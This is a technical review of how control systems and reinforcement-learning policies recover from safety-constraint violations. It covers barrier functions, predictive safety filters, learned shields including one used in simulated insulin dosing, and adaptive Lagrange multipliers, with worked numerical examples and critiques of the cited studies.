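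*Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) gives the shortest physically possible recovery time as the initial violation divided by the smallest rate at which the controller can push h upward. A designer can compute this before deployment. Any force that pushes the system away from the safe set reduces that rate. If the floor slopes and the robot slides inward at 0.2 meters per second, its maximum outward speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3 meters per second, and the minimum recovery time rises from 2 seconds to 3.3. If the robot slides inward at 0.5 meters per second, it cannot get out because the slide cancels all of its outward speed.

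Inertia makes recovery harder, because motors control force and not speed. Suppose a robot is 1 meter inside the unsafe region and can accelerate at 1 meter per second squared. Starting from rest, it reaches the edge in 1.4 seconds. If it starts out moving inward at 1 meter per second, it takes 1 second to stop, 1.5 meters from the edge, and another 1.7 seconds to get out. Since h = −1 at the start in both cases, a recovery bound that uses only h is the same for both. The moving robot also breaks the barrier rule immediately, since no finite force can reverse its velocity instantly.

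In 2016, Ames and colleagues called it an open question how to design barrier functions for systems with this kind of delayed response to force when inputs are limited. Ten years later, Li, Chen and colleagues still list extending their work to such systems as future work, as do Chen, Cassandras and colleagues.

Limits on acceleration also cause conflicts between recovery and other requirements. In a simulated roundabout where vehicles could speed up or brake by at most 4 meters per second squared, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues counted the time steps per vehicle at which no conflict-free merging order existed:

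| Response to an initial violation | Balanced traffic | Unbalanced traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier rule, with an emergency response when it can't hold | 0.54 | 1.26 | 0.73 |
| Fixed-time rule | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Power rule | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Exact-time curve | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The power rule did nearly as well as the exact-time curve, perhaps because its settings had been optimized separately to fit the acceleration limits. The fixed-time rule was not tuned this way, so the gap between it and the power rule may reflect tuning more than the shape of the rule.

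In some states, a violation is unavoidable even though it has not happened yet. A car traveling at 10 meters per second, 10 meters from a wall, needs 12.5 meters to stop if its brakes can slow it by at most 4 meters per second squared. It will hit the wall, even though its distance to the wall, h, is still positive. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) states that when inputs are limited, a controller will probably be unable to keep the system inside the safe set as the designer first defined it. Subtracting the braking distance from h solves the problem for the car, but the right correction for a complicated machine may be unknown.

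Another way to check whether a system can recover is to simulate a backup policy, such as full braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system within N steps to a region where it can stay safe. A failed check doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, because a different backup policy might work. For example, a car that can't brake in time may still be able to swerve.

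### Predictive safety filters

An action can satisfy a barrier rule now and still lead to a state from which the system can't brake in time. A *predictive safety filter* guards against this by checking a whole plan. Each time the policy proposes an action, the filter searches for a sequence of actions over the next N steps that respects the force limits, keeps every predicted state in the safe set, and ends in a smaller terminal set, where a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter picks a sequence whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal, and applies that action.

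If a gust has already blown a car out of its lane, no such plan exists, and the filter has no action to offer just when the car most needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solve this by softening the constraints. Each predicted state may exceed them by an amount called *slack*, at a price. The filter then solves two problems at every step:

1. It finds the smallest total slack that any plan can achieve, with a heavy weight on missing the terminal set.
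2. It holds those slack values fixed, finds a plan that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, and applies the first action.

If a plan without slack exists, the policy has as much freedom as under an ordinary filter with slightly stricter constraints. If none exists, the policy can influence the action only within the range of plans that use the least slack.

Softening the constraints doesn't by itself guarantee that the system returns to its safe set. Suppose the best plan has slacks of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.2. One step later, the filter could continue with this plan, but because nothing forces the total to decrease, it could also switch to a new plan that again has a total slack of 0.2 and again puts the violation two steps away.

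Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the constraints slightly stricter for each further step into the future, say by 0.01. After each time step, every planned state is one step closer to the present, so its constraint is 0.01 looser. Continuing the old plan now has a penalty of only 0.18, so the best plan's penalty can't be higher.

When the plan misses the terminal set, the filter relies on a barrier function for that set, which ensures that one more step reduces the miss. With a large enough weight on the miss, the minimum total slack falls at every step whenever it is above zero. This minimum slack then behaves like a barrier function, and the state converges to the region where the filter needs no slack.

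The proof holds only if the model is correct, there are no further disturbances, and the starting state's minimum slack is below a certain level. Like the exponential rule, the filter has no proven deadline for returning the system to the safe set.

In one of Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulations, a car with a target speed of 5 meters per second had to stay within 2 meters of a center line. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. All the sample runs that started from the outermost states covered by the proof converged, but they report no recovery times.

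### Model error and delay

Suppose a steady wind that the model leaves out pushes the robot deeper into the hazard at 0.1 meters per second. If the robot commands only the minimum outward speed required by the exponential rule with α = 1, it stays in the hazard permanently, stopping 10 centimeters inside, where that speed exactly cancels the wind. Under the power rule with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it also stays in the hazard permanently, but stops 1 centimeter inside.

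Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under a small persistent disturbance, the system still approaches a set slightly larger than the safe set, and the extra margin grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance fades quickly enough near the edge, the system approaches the safe set itself. A designer who knows the size of the disturbance can compensate by defining h for a set slightly smaller than the real safe set.

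Delay postpones the first correction. With 0.2 seconds between measurement and action, a robot that enters a hazard at 1 meter per second is 20 centimeters deep before it responds. Delay also limits how large α can be. Suppose the policy keeps pushing toward the hazard, so that the robot always moves exactly at the limit of the exponential rule, but the controller works from a measurement that is τ seconds old. The motion then follows

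dh/dt = −α·h(t − τ)

A standard result for equations of this type is that h swings back and forth across zero if ατ is above 1/e (about 0.37), and that the swings grow if ατ is above π/2 (about 1.57). With α = 1, a lag of 0.2 seconds causes no swings. Raising α to 10 would make the return ten times as fast if there were no lag, but with the same lag ατ is 2, so the robot swings in and out of the hazard, going further each time.

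### When the model or the barrier is learned

Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, tested recovery with a partly unknown model. They wrote h by hand, but their controller had to learn one constant in the equations of motion while steering the system back. The controller tracks an upper bound on its estimation error and adds a matching safety margin to the power rule. The recovery bound is then the same as for a known model, provided the inputs are strong enough to satisfy the stricter rule.

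In the simulation, the system started at h = −1.35 with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for a bound of 2.324 seconds. The true constant was 2, and two of the three controllers started from a guess of 0:

| Controller | First return to h = 0 | h after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true constant | 0.636 s | 1.20 |
| Learns the constant and adds a margin | 0.528 s | 1.18 |
| Keeps the wrong guess, no margin | 0.707 s | −5.32 |

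The controller with the wrong constant returned the system to the safe set almost as quickly as the others did, but the system then left again and ended up about four times as far outside, measured by h, as it had started. If recovery were judged only by the time to first re-entry, this run would have counted as a success.

The other two controllers took less than 30 percent of the time the bound allows, probably because they also had to pull the system toward a goal inside the safe set, which at the start required a faster response than the barrier rule did. The learning controller's initial bound on the estimation error was also exactly right, an advantage a real controller might lack.

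Recovery tests that use a neural network as the barrier function are hard to find. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural barrier function h on recorded states, with penalties that push h above a small positive value on safe states and below a small negative value on unsafe ones. Its bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set apply only to systems that start inside the learned set.

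Penalties on the sign of a learned barrier function h train the network to locate the edge of the safe set, but a controller outside the set needs the slope of h to steer back. If the network outputs −1 everywhere in the middle of a hazard, the slope there is zero, and no action satisfies the barrier rule. Checking that the barrier classifies states correctly won't reveal this problem, so a designer who relies on it for recovery should also test it from unsafe starting states.

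## Replacing unsafe actions with a shield or recovery policy

Barrier functions and predictive filters need equations of motion, which nobody has for many systems, such as a robot arm nudging loose blocks or a patient responding to insulin. A designer can instead train a network on recorded experience to predict which actions lead to violations, and replace those actions when the policy proposes them. The evidence for this approach comes from training runs, simulated tests of finished policies, and one experiment on a physical robot. Nearly all of it concerns how often violations happen rather than how long they last.

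### Handing control to a second policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, set the pattern for the learned version. Their *task policy* learns to earn reward and ignores safety, while their *recovery policy* learns only to reduce risk. A third network, the *critic*, estimates how risky an action is. At every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the robot takes that action.
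3. If the estimate is at or below a limit ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it takes an action from the recovery policy.

"Discounted" means that a certain violation k steps away counts as γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. If c is 1 when the current state is in violation and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.3. A certain collision six steps away has a Q of 0.26 and one five steps away has a Q of 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over five steps before the collision. Lowering ε to 0.1 moves the takeover to ten steps before. That leaves more time to brake, but a robot whose only route passes close to a hazard may then never reach its goal. Raising γ also makes the takeover earlier. If γ is too high, though, the critic gives high estimates almost everywhere and can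 no longer tell safe states from unsafe ones.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a task in which a robot arm has to pull out one block without toppling the others. They found few violations over a range of values for ε. The penalty-based methods in their comparison were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

The critic needs examples of violations, so the experimenters collected some beforehand, for instance by steering toward the nearest obstacle. For the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough. The algorithm stores each step with the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy acted instead, so the task policy can learn what its unsafe proposals lead to. Without this relabeling, the arm rarely completed the task.

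On six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles, the ratio was about 3 times that of the next best method, over three runs per algorithm.

### Avoiding a violation and ending one

Every episode in the Recovery RL experiments ended at the first violation, so the robot could not return to compliance. The results show that Recovery RL avoids violations, but they don't include recovery times.

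The critic's formula has the same limitation. In a state that already violates the constraint, c is 1 and the second term vanishes, so Q is 1 for every action. Minimizing Q then does not favor driving out of a hazard over driving deeper into it. A learned barrier function that is flat inside a hazard causes the same problem.

To train the policy to return to safety, a designer could let episodes continue after a violation and drop the factor (1 − c). Q would then be the discounted number of future steps in violation, so minimizing it would favor leaving the hazard sooner. With γ = 0.9, Q would be 2.7 for a robot that leaves after 3 steps and stays out, and 6.5 for one that leaves after 10. The limit ε would need a new value because Q would no longer be a probability.

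In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor. That works only if the warning comes early enough, and for a robot that acts ten times per second, five steps of warning is half a second.

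On the two block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than a network that produced actions directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

### Switching back and forth

Later work changed when the recovery policy learns and how it interacts with the task policy. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) trains the critic and the recovery policy before the task policy, without any task reward, so that both can serve as general-purpose guides. Because the critic learns from a robot that acts at random, it estimates the danger of continuing to act at random, which may differ a lot from the danger under a trained policy.

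Wang and colleagues also describe a problem that affects any pair of policies with a switching rule. When a hazard lies directly between a robot and its goal, the task policy drives toward the goal until the risk estimate exceeds the limit. The recovery policy then backs away, the estimate falls, and the task policy drives forward again. They found that robots could get stuck in this loop even after training had converged. If the limit is too loose, the robot may also clip the hazard on every pass, and its record would show repeated violations, each followed by a quick recovery.

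One remedy is a training bonus that rewards the task policy, in high-risk states, for proposing actions close to those of the recovery policy. The bonus disappears in low-risk states. In robot navigation tests, it significantly reduced violations and improved the ratio of reward to cost.

If retraining is impossible, a designer can set separate limits for switching to the recovery policy and back. For example, the recovery policy could take over when the risk estimate rises above 0.3 and return control only once it falls below 0.1. This reduces the number of switches, but the task policy still heads for the same hazard, so the robot may just go back and forth over a longer distance.

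### Shields that infer the dynamics while running

A critic that was accurate in training can fail when the floor changes. Suppose a robot drives at 1 meter per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, so it stops in 25 centimeters. If the recovery policy takes control 30 centimeters from a hazard, the robot stops in time. On a slippery floor that halves its deceleration, the robot needs 50 centimeters to stop and slides 20 centimeters into the hazard. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm than skipping the pretraining, but they did not change the dynamics in that test.

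Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that re-estimates the dynamics as the robot drives. It observes what each action did to the robot's state, and predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several pretrained networks:

predicted s′ = b₁·g₁(s, a) + … + b_k·g_k(s, a)

The networks g stay frozen, and the shield fits only the coefficients b to observed transitions, using least squares. The policy also receives these coefficients as input, so both the policy and the shield can adapt without retraining.

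If the robot is far enough from every hazard, the policy acts unchecked. Otherwise, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts how far each would leave the robot from the nearest hazard. It subtracts a margin for prediction error from each distance, adjusting the margin so that about 2 percent of errors exceed it. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates that pass.

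If no candidate action passes, the shield picks the one with the highest score. When a robot is deep inside a hazard, every candidate fails because none can get it out in one step, but the scores still rank the candidates by how far each moves the robot toward the edge. The shield can therefore steer the robot out, which Recovery RL's critic can't do.

Selecting among sampled actions helps only if the policy proposes a suitable one. If 5 percent of the policy's proposals lead out of the unsafe region, ten samples include at least one such action 40 percent of the time, and fifty samples do so 92 percent of the time. In experiments with 5 to 50 candidates, Kwon and colleagues found that the number of candidates had no consistent effect on cost, which they attribute to prediction errors and random sampling.

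They also prove a bound on the long-run share of steps with a cost:

cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄·(1 − δ)

Here δ is the allowed chance of a prediction error larger than the margin, and ε̄ is the share of steps at which no safe action is available. The Car robot's usual threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode is a cost rate of 2.5 percent. With δ at 2 percent, the bound guarantees that rate only if ε̄ is at most about 0.5 percent, or five steps per episode. A single six-step drive out of a hazard would exceed that limit, so the bound is informative only for a robot that rarely runs out of safe actions.

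In training, each episode multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used factors outside that range (0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5) and added obstacles. Across four tasks and two robots, the shield balanced return and cost consistently well when Kwon and colleagues combined it with a training method that discourages high-cost actions, and somewhat less consistently on its own. The comparison algorithms received the true factors as input. Of these, CPO and Sauté RL kept costs low but gave up return, and the others varied widely. Because the tests changed the obstacles and the dynamics together, we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from inferring the dynamics.

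Results within the training range suggest that the shield itself helps only modestly. On the Car robot's goal task, a Lagrangian method called RCPO had a cost rate of 2.2 percent. Adding the shield and the training method gave rates between 1.8 and 2.7 percent, depending on the number of candidates. The biggest improvement was for another Lagrangian method, PPO-Lag, on a task where a simpler robot drives in circles. Its cost rate fell from 13.4 percent to between 2.0 and 4.3 percent, but the training method alone lowered it to 2.2 percent.

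The physical properties stayed fixed within each episode, so none of these tests covers a floor that becomes slippery halfway through. The margin would probably change first. In the basic version of the method, the margin after 500 steps is the tenth-largest error so far, so ten steps with larger errors are enough to raise it. The coefficients could take much longer. If the fit gave equal weight to every past transition, data from the old floor would remain in the majority for another 500 steps. In the meantime, the shield would have a wide margin around poor predictions, and the fallback would choose more of the actions.

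### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Minjae Kwon also led the diabetes study, which tested a related shield on simulated treatment. Every five minutes, a policy recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, either of which can be zero. The aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and *time in range* is the share of time glucose is within that range.

The study covers eight algorithms, three types of diabetes treatment (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups (children, adolescents and adults), which makes 72 combinations. Each policy trained on one virtual patient, then treated nine others from the same group for seven simulated days without further training.

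On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the study's example of a safety standard, a time in range above 80 percent and a clinical risk index below 5. On unseen patients, none did when averaged over all groups. The eighth, PCPO, had failed to learn the task at all. The table gives time in range in percent, averaged over all groups, and the percentage points that the shield added on unseen patients:

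| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Shield's gain, type 1 | Shield's gain, type 2 with pump | Shield's gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
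| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The study's headline gains of 13 to 14 percent are percentage points, and they apply to CPO and PPO-Lag on type 2 diabetes with a pump. A gain of 14 points equals about 3.4 hours a day. For the other two treatment types, the same algorithms gained 4 to 8 points, which brought PPO-Lag back within the standard for both. CPO had already met the standard for type 1 without the shield, but for type 2 without a pump it still fell short with the shield, with a risk index of 5.2.

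The shield adjusts the policy's probabilities and doesn't plan treatment itself, so it can do little for a policy as poor as PCPO's. It still helped in a separate test in which patients followed only half of the recommendations, adding 3.6 points for CPO and 5.0 for PPO-Lag, averaged over the three treatment types.

### What time in range leaves out

A time in range of 80 percent over seven days leaves 33.6 hours outside the range, which could be 67 excursions of half an hour each or four of more than eight hours. The study doesn't report the number of excursions, so their average length can't be calculated. It does give rates of "events" below 70 and above 180, but these can't be shares of time, because for CPO on type 1 diabetes without a shield, they and the time in range add up to only 94.5 percent. They can't be counts of excursions either, because they are percentages.

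Time in range limits how long an excursion can last. In a single seven-day run with 95 percent of the time in range, no excursion can last longer than 8.4 hours. That is a weak limit for low blood glucose, which can become dangerous much faster.

The shield's rules suggest that it prevents excursions more than it shortens them. While glucose is at 80 or above, the shield predicts the next two hours for the policy's likeliest insulin doses, each combined with every meal size. It then lowers the probability of any combination for which the prediction falls below 80 or rises above a limit set somewhat under 180. During an excursion, what happens depends on the glucose level:

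- **Below 60**, a fixed rule promotes fast carbohydrates and penalizes every insulin dose, whatever the model predicts.
- **From 60 to 80**, the predictive check is off, because small errors near the boundary had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. A patient at 65 depends on the policy and on the simulator's own rules, which block insulin below 70 and let a recommended meal through immediately.
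- **Above 180**, every combination fails the check, because the predicted maximum includes the current reading. All of them get the same penalty, so the shield doesn't favor the dose that would bring glucose down fastest.

Taken literally, the last case shifts probability toward unchecked doses. The penalty lowers a combination's odds by a factor of at least 150 or so, but doses outside the policy's few most likely are neither checked nor penalized. If those doses had a combined probability of 10 percent, it would rise to about 94 percent. A shield designed for recovery could instead rank all doses by how long the model predicts glucose will stay above 180.

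A forced correction can overshoot and cause a violation in the opposite direction. Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules, which requires carbohydrates when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and insulin when it is above 250 mg/dL and little insulin is still active. For CPO on type 1 diabetes, this shield cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4 to 1.8 percent, but its corrections overshot and raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 percent. With the predictive shield, the rates were 5.5 percent for low events and 0.2 percent for high events.

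The predictive shield's protection against low glucose depends on the 10 mg/dL margin between its limit of 80 and the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with high probability, provided the model is unlikely to overestimate glucose by more than the margin. On unseen patients, the model's average error (apparently also in mg/dL) exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups and reached 30 for children with type 1 diabetes. The average includes underestimates, which don't weaken this protection, but errors this large make the condition hard to meet. Fitting the model's coefficients to each patient, much as the robot shield does for each floor, reduced the error by only 1 to 10 percent.

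Looking two hours ahead is also slow. With CPO, the test runs took 346 seconds with the predictive shield and 11 seconds without it. That hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart, but it would make the method too slow for most robots. The robot shield, which looks only one or two steps ahead, lengthened an episode of the Car robot's goal task from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds.

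## Updating the penalty on cost while the policy runs

Shields and recovery policies replace individual actions without accounting for the cost the system has already accumulated. A policy that takes the Lagrange multiplier as an input can respond to accumulated cost, because the multiplier is updated from the measured cost during deployment. This correction is slower than a shield's, but it requires only a measured cost, not a prediction of which actions are dangerous. The evidence comes from theorems about long-run averages and from simulations of mobile networks, a power grid and patrolling robots.

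### Why no fixed multiplier is enough

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call their method state-augmented learning because they add the multiplier λ to the state that the policy observes. Training draws values of λ at random, and the policy learns to maximize the weighted reward for each value. In deployment, λ starts at zero and is updated as usual after each short run of steps.

In their monitoring example, a robot moves between a base and two regions, A and B. From the base it has to go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Tossing a coin between the two permitted moves at every step solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

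No fixed pair of multipliers produces this behavior. Suppose each step at the base earns 1, each step in A earns λ_A, and each step in B earns λ_B:

- If both multipliers are below 1, the robot returns to the base whenever it can. It spends half its time there, which leaves too little for A and B.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the robot earns most by staying in that region forever.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so training has no reason to find the right one.

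Updating the multipliers solves the problem by switching between policies, so that the requirement holds on average even though it fails in every single run. With the step size of 0.5 that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used, a run without any visit to A raises λ_A by 0.17, and a run spent entirely in A lowers it by 0.33. As long as λ_A stays above zero, it tracks how far the robot has fallen short in A. Once λ_A passes 1 and is the larger of the two multipliers, the robot goes to A and stays there until either condition stops holding.

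Fixed multipliers also do badly in a more realistic task. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, simulated buildings with solar panels and batteries. Together the buildings had to keep their average use of the grid below 27 percent of peak demand, and each also had to meet its own demand eventually. Only 7 of 414 fixed pairs of multipliers satisfied both requirements. When the multipliers were updated while the policy ran, the buildings stayed within the grid limit in all ten test runs, and postponed demand did not pile up. The count of 7 is low partly because the search covered many extreme values, but an engineer would not know in advance which values are extreme.

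Supplying the multiplier as an input also avoids the delay of relearning the policy whenever the multiplier changes. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared the two approaches, the relearned policy switched regions about 8,000 runs of steps after the multiplier passed 1, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. Their state-augmented policy switched immediately. The relearning method used a much smaller step size, so the two delays aren't directly comparable.

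### What the long-run guarantee leaves open

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove their main theorem under four assumptions: some policy meets every constraint with some margin, the measured signals are bounded, each run gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average, and the policy is optimal for each multiplier value. Then, with probability 1, the average over all time meets every constraint. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best achievable, where η is the step size of the multiplier update and B is the largest possible gap between a single step's signal and its required average.

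The theorem doesn't limit how long a violation can last. No finite period affects an average over infinite time, so a robot could exceed its threshold for its first thousand episodes and still satisfy the guarantee. It could also alternate forever between weeks above the threshold and weeks below it, as long as the long-run average stays within the threshold. Recovery time depends on how far each update moves the multiplier and how strongly the policy responds.

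### An energy-saving controller for mobile networks

Ko, Jeong and Hong did this for their method, ATTUNE, in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*. In their simulation, seven small cells serve 100 users. Every 60 seconds, an energy-saving policy decides which cells to switch off. A separate load-balancing policy, which might come from another vendor, shifts users between the cells that are on. The cost is the share of users who have no coverage or get less than 80 percent of the data rate they need. One traffic cycle lasts 3,600 simulated seconds and represents a day.

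Only the energy-saving policy receives the multiplier, which changes once per cycle. With C for the cycle's measured cost and d for the target, the update is

λ ← λ · exp(α(C − d)/d)

and λ must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The step size α is 0.5 in most of the experiments. If d is 0.05 and the measured cost is 0.10, λ grows by a factor of 1.65. The rule multiplies instead of adding because the useful values of λ differ by more than a factor of ten.

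The rule can raise the penalty faster than it can lower it. Since the cost is never negative, (C − d)/d is never below −1, so log λ falls by at most α per cycle. Increases are limited only by the cost when every user loses service. A single cycle with a cost of 0.25 raises log λ by 2, and lowering it by 2 again takes at least four cycles. This asymmetry favors safety because the response to a severe violation is fast and the return to normal operation is slow. It makes little difference for a mild violation.

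A policy can recover only to cost levels that the multipliers (λ) used in its training can produce. Ko and colleagues tried drawing λ from a narrow range, but most of the resulting policies could not reach the strictest and loosest cost levels of interest. Policies trained on a wide range covered more levels, but most of their training went to irrelevant ones, and they saved 7 to 9 percentage points less energy than policies trained for a single target. ATTUNE instead draws target cost levels evenly and keeps a table of the multiplier that currently produces each level. All five of its training runs covered all three levels tested, with energy savings close to those of the single-target policies.

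### Faster response, larger fluctuations

Let e be the difference between log λ and the value at which the expected cost is exactly d. Near that value, the expected cost is roughly d − d·a·e, where a measures how strongly the policy responds. If a is 0.4, for example, raising log λ by 0.1 lowers the expected cost by 4 percent of d. Substituting this into the update gives

next e = (1 − αa)·e + (α/d)·noise

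where the noise is the difference between the measured and the expected cost. Each update removes a share αa of the expected error. The time constant, the time in which the error falls to about 37 percent of its starting value, is roughly P/(αa), where P is the length of an update period.

The noise keeps log λ moving even when conditions are steady. If the noise has variance ω², the variance of log λ settles at

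αω² / (d²(2a − αa²))

With αa = 0.2, the expected error after n updates is 0.8ⁿ of its starting value, so a reduction of 90 percent takes 11 updates. Doubling the step size cuts this to 5 but multiplies the variance by 2.25:

| αa | Updates until the expected error is 90 percent smaller | Variance of log λ, relative to αa = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.25 |
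| 0.8 | 2 | 6 |

Above αa = 1, the expected error changes sign at every update, and above 2 it grows.

Shorter update periods hardly improve this trade-off. Updating ten times as often with a tenth of the step size leaves the time constant unchanged, but each measurement is noisier because it averages over less data. Starting from αa = 0.2, this change reduces the variance of log λ by only about 9 percent.

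The formulas fit the simulations fairly well. For ATTUNE with a target of 0.05, the predicted time constant was five to six cycles. The predicted standard deviation of log λ was 0.45 over 30 cycles, and the measured value was 0.46. In a test with another policy, making the step size eight times larger increased the fluctuations by a factor of 3.5, and the predicted factor was 3.2. The formulas assume that the cost changes smoothly with λ, so they don't apply to the monitoring robot, which switches abruptly when a multiplier passes 1.

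When λ fluctuates, so does the cost. With ATTUNE's measured sensitivity of about 0.33 and the predicted long-run standard deviation of 0.52 for λ, the expected cost per cycle varies by about 0.009 around a target of 0.05. A controller whose average cost equals the target therefore exceeds the target in roughly half of all cycles.

Ko and colleagues also checked whether updating the multiplier makes cells switch on and off more often than keeping it fixed. At equal service levels, they found no significant difference.

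### The excess cost of adapting

An exact identity links the multiplier's movement to the accumulated cost. Each update adds α(C − d)/d to log λ. If λ stays clear of its limits, adding up N updates and rearranging gives

average cost − d = d · (final log λ − initial log λ) / (αN)

The identity needs no assumptions about the policy, the traffic or the noise. Because λ has limits, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as N grows, so the average cost approaches the target. In the worst case this can be slow. For example, if log λ can vary over a range of 7 (a factor of about 1,100 in λ) and α = 0.5, the identity guarantees an average within 10 percent of the target only after 140 cycles.

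The identity also gives the total excess cost of adapting to harder conditions. Suppose heavier traffic requires log λ to rise by 2. Multiplying the identity by N gives a net excess over the target of 2d/α, so doubling the step size α halves the excess. For d = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the excess is 0.2, which equals four cycles at twice the permitted cost. The total is the same whether the network has a short, severe violation or a long, mild one.

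"Net" means that cycles below the target offset cycles above it, which is the error cancellation described earlier. If λ ends where it started, the average cost equals the target, however far individual cycles exceeded it.

### How long adaptation took in simulation

In the basic test, λ started at about 1 and conditions stayed constant. The initial transient lasted 2 to 9 cycles. The average cost over the last 15 of 30 cycles was within 0.005 of the target for all five training runs and all three targets (0.03, 0.05 and 0.10).

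Ko and colleagues then made 20 new pairs by combining energy-saving policies with load-balancing policies from other training runs. With a fixed multiplier and a target cost of 0.05, 10 of the pairs exceeded the target, and only 6 were within 0.005 of it. When the multiplier was updated while the policies ran, all 20 were within 0.005. An older controller saved slightly more energy at a slightly lower cost (26.0 percent at 0.045, compared with ATTUNE's 25.2 percent at about 0.05), but unlike ATTUNE, it had to be recalibrated for each pair.

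Pairs trained under different traffic loads were a harder test. When the energy-saving policy had trained with 75 users and its partner with 100, a fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 0.135 with 100 users, nearly three times the target. Updating the multiplier brought 12 of the 20 pairs within 0.005 of the target. In the reverse case, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 0.077, and updating it brought 18 of the 20 pairs within the same margin. These are the study's clearest cases of feedback correcting a sustained violation.

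The test closest to real operation ran for 240 cycles, with a change every 40. The target dropped to 0.03 and returned to 0.05, the load dropped from 100 users to 75 and returned, and then the partner policy changed. In the last ten cycles of each segment, at least four of the five training runs were within 0.005 of the target. The median time to get that close was 11 cycles after the partner change and 18 to 19 cycles (almost three weeks, if a cycle is a day) after the load changes and the return to the looser target.

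These figures differ from recovery times in two ways. Each reading is an average over ten cycles since the change, so 10 is the lowest possible result, and 11 could mean that the network adapted almost immediately. The figures also include changes that cause no violation. After the load dropped, service was better than required, and slow adaptation only wasted energy. A fixed multiplier gave a cost of 0.019 at this load, and at that cost log λ falls by only 0.31 per cycle. The required fall of about 2 would take more than six cycles even if log λ kept falling at that rate.

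When Ko and colleagues shortened the segments to 20 cycles, only two of the five training runs were on target at the end of two segments. One followed a drop in load, and the other followed a loosening of the target. Both changes require λ to fall, and λ falls more slowly than it rises.

### Starting closer to the right value

The distance that λ has to travel also depends on where it starts. Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, studied transmitters that must give each user a minimum data rate, with one multiplier per user. They point out that a small step size combined with a poor starting value produces a long run of bad decisions. After K updates, their bound on the remaining gap is

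ηS²/2 + D²/(2ηK)

where η is the step size, S bounds the typical size of the measured signals, and D is the distance from the starting multipliers to the best ones. The gap measures how far the average multipliers are from optimal, and not the violation itself.

The first term persists however long the policy runs, but a smaller step size reduces it. The second term shrinks over time, but more slowly when the step size is small. The two are equal after D²/(ηS)² updates. By this bound, starting ten times closer to the best multipliers makes the transient 100 times shorter without adding any fluctuation. Uslu and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict good starting multipliers from the layout of the wireless network.

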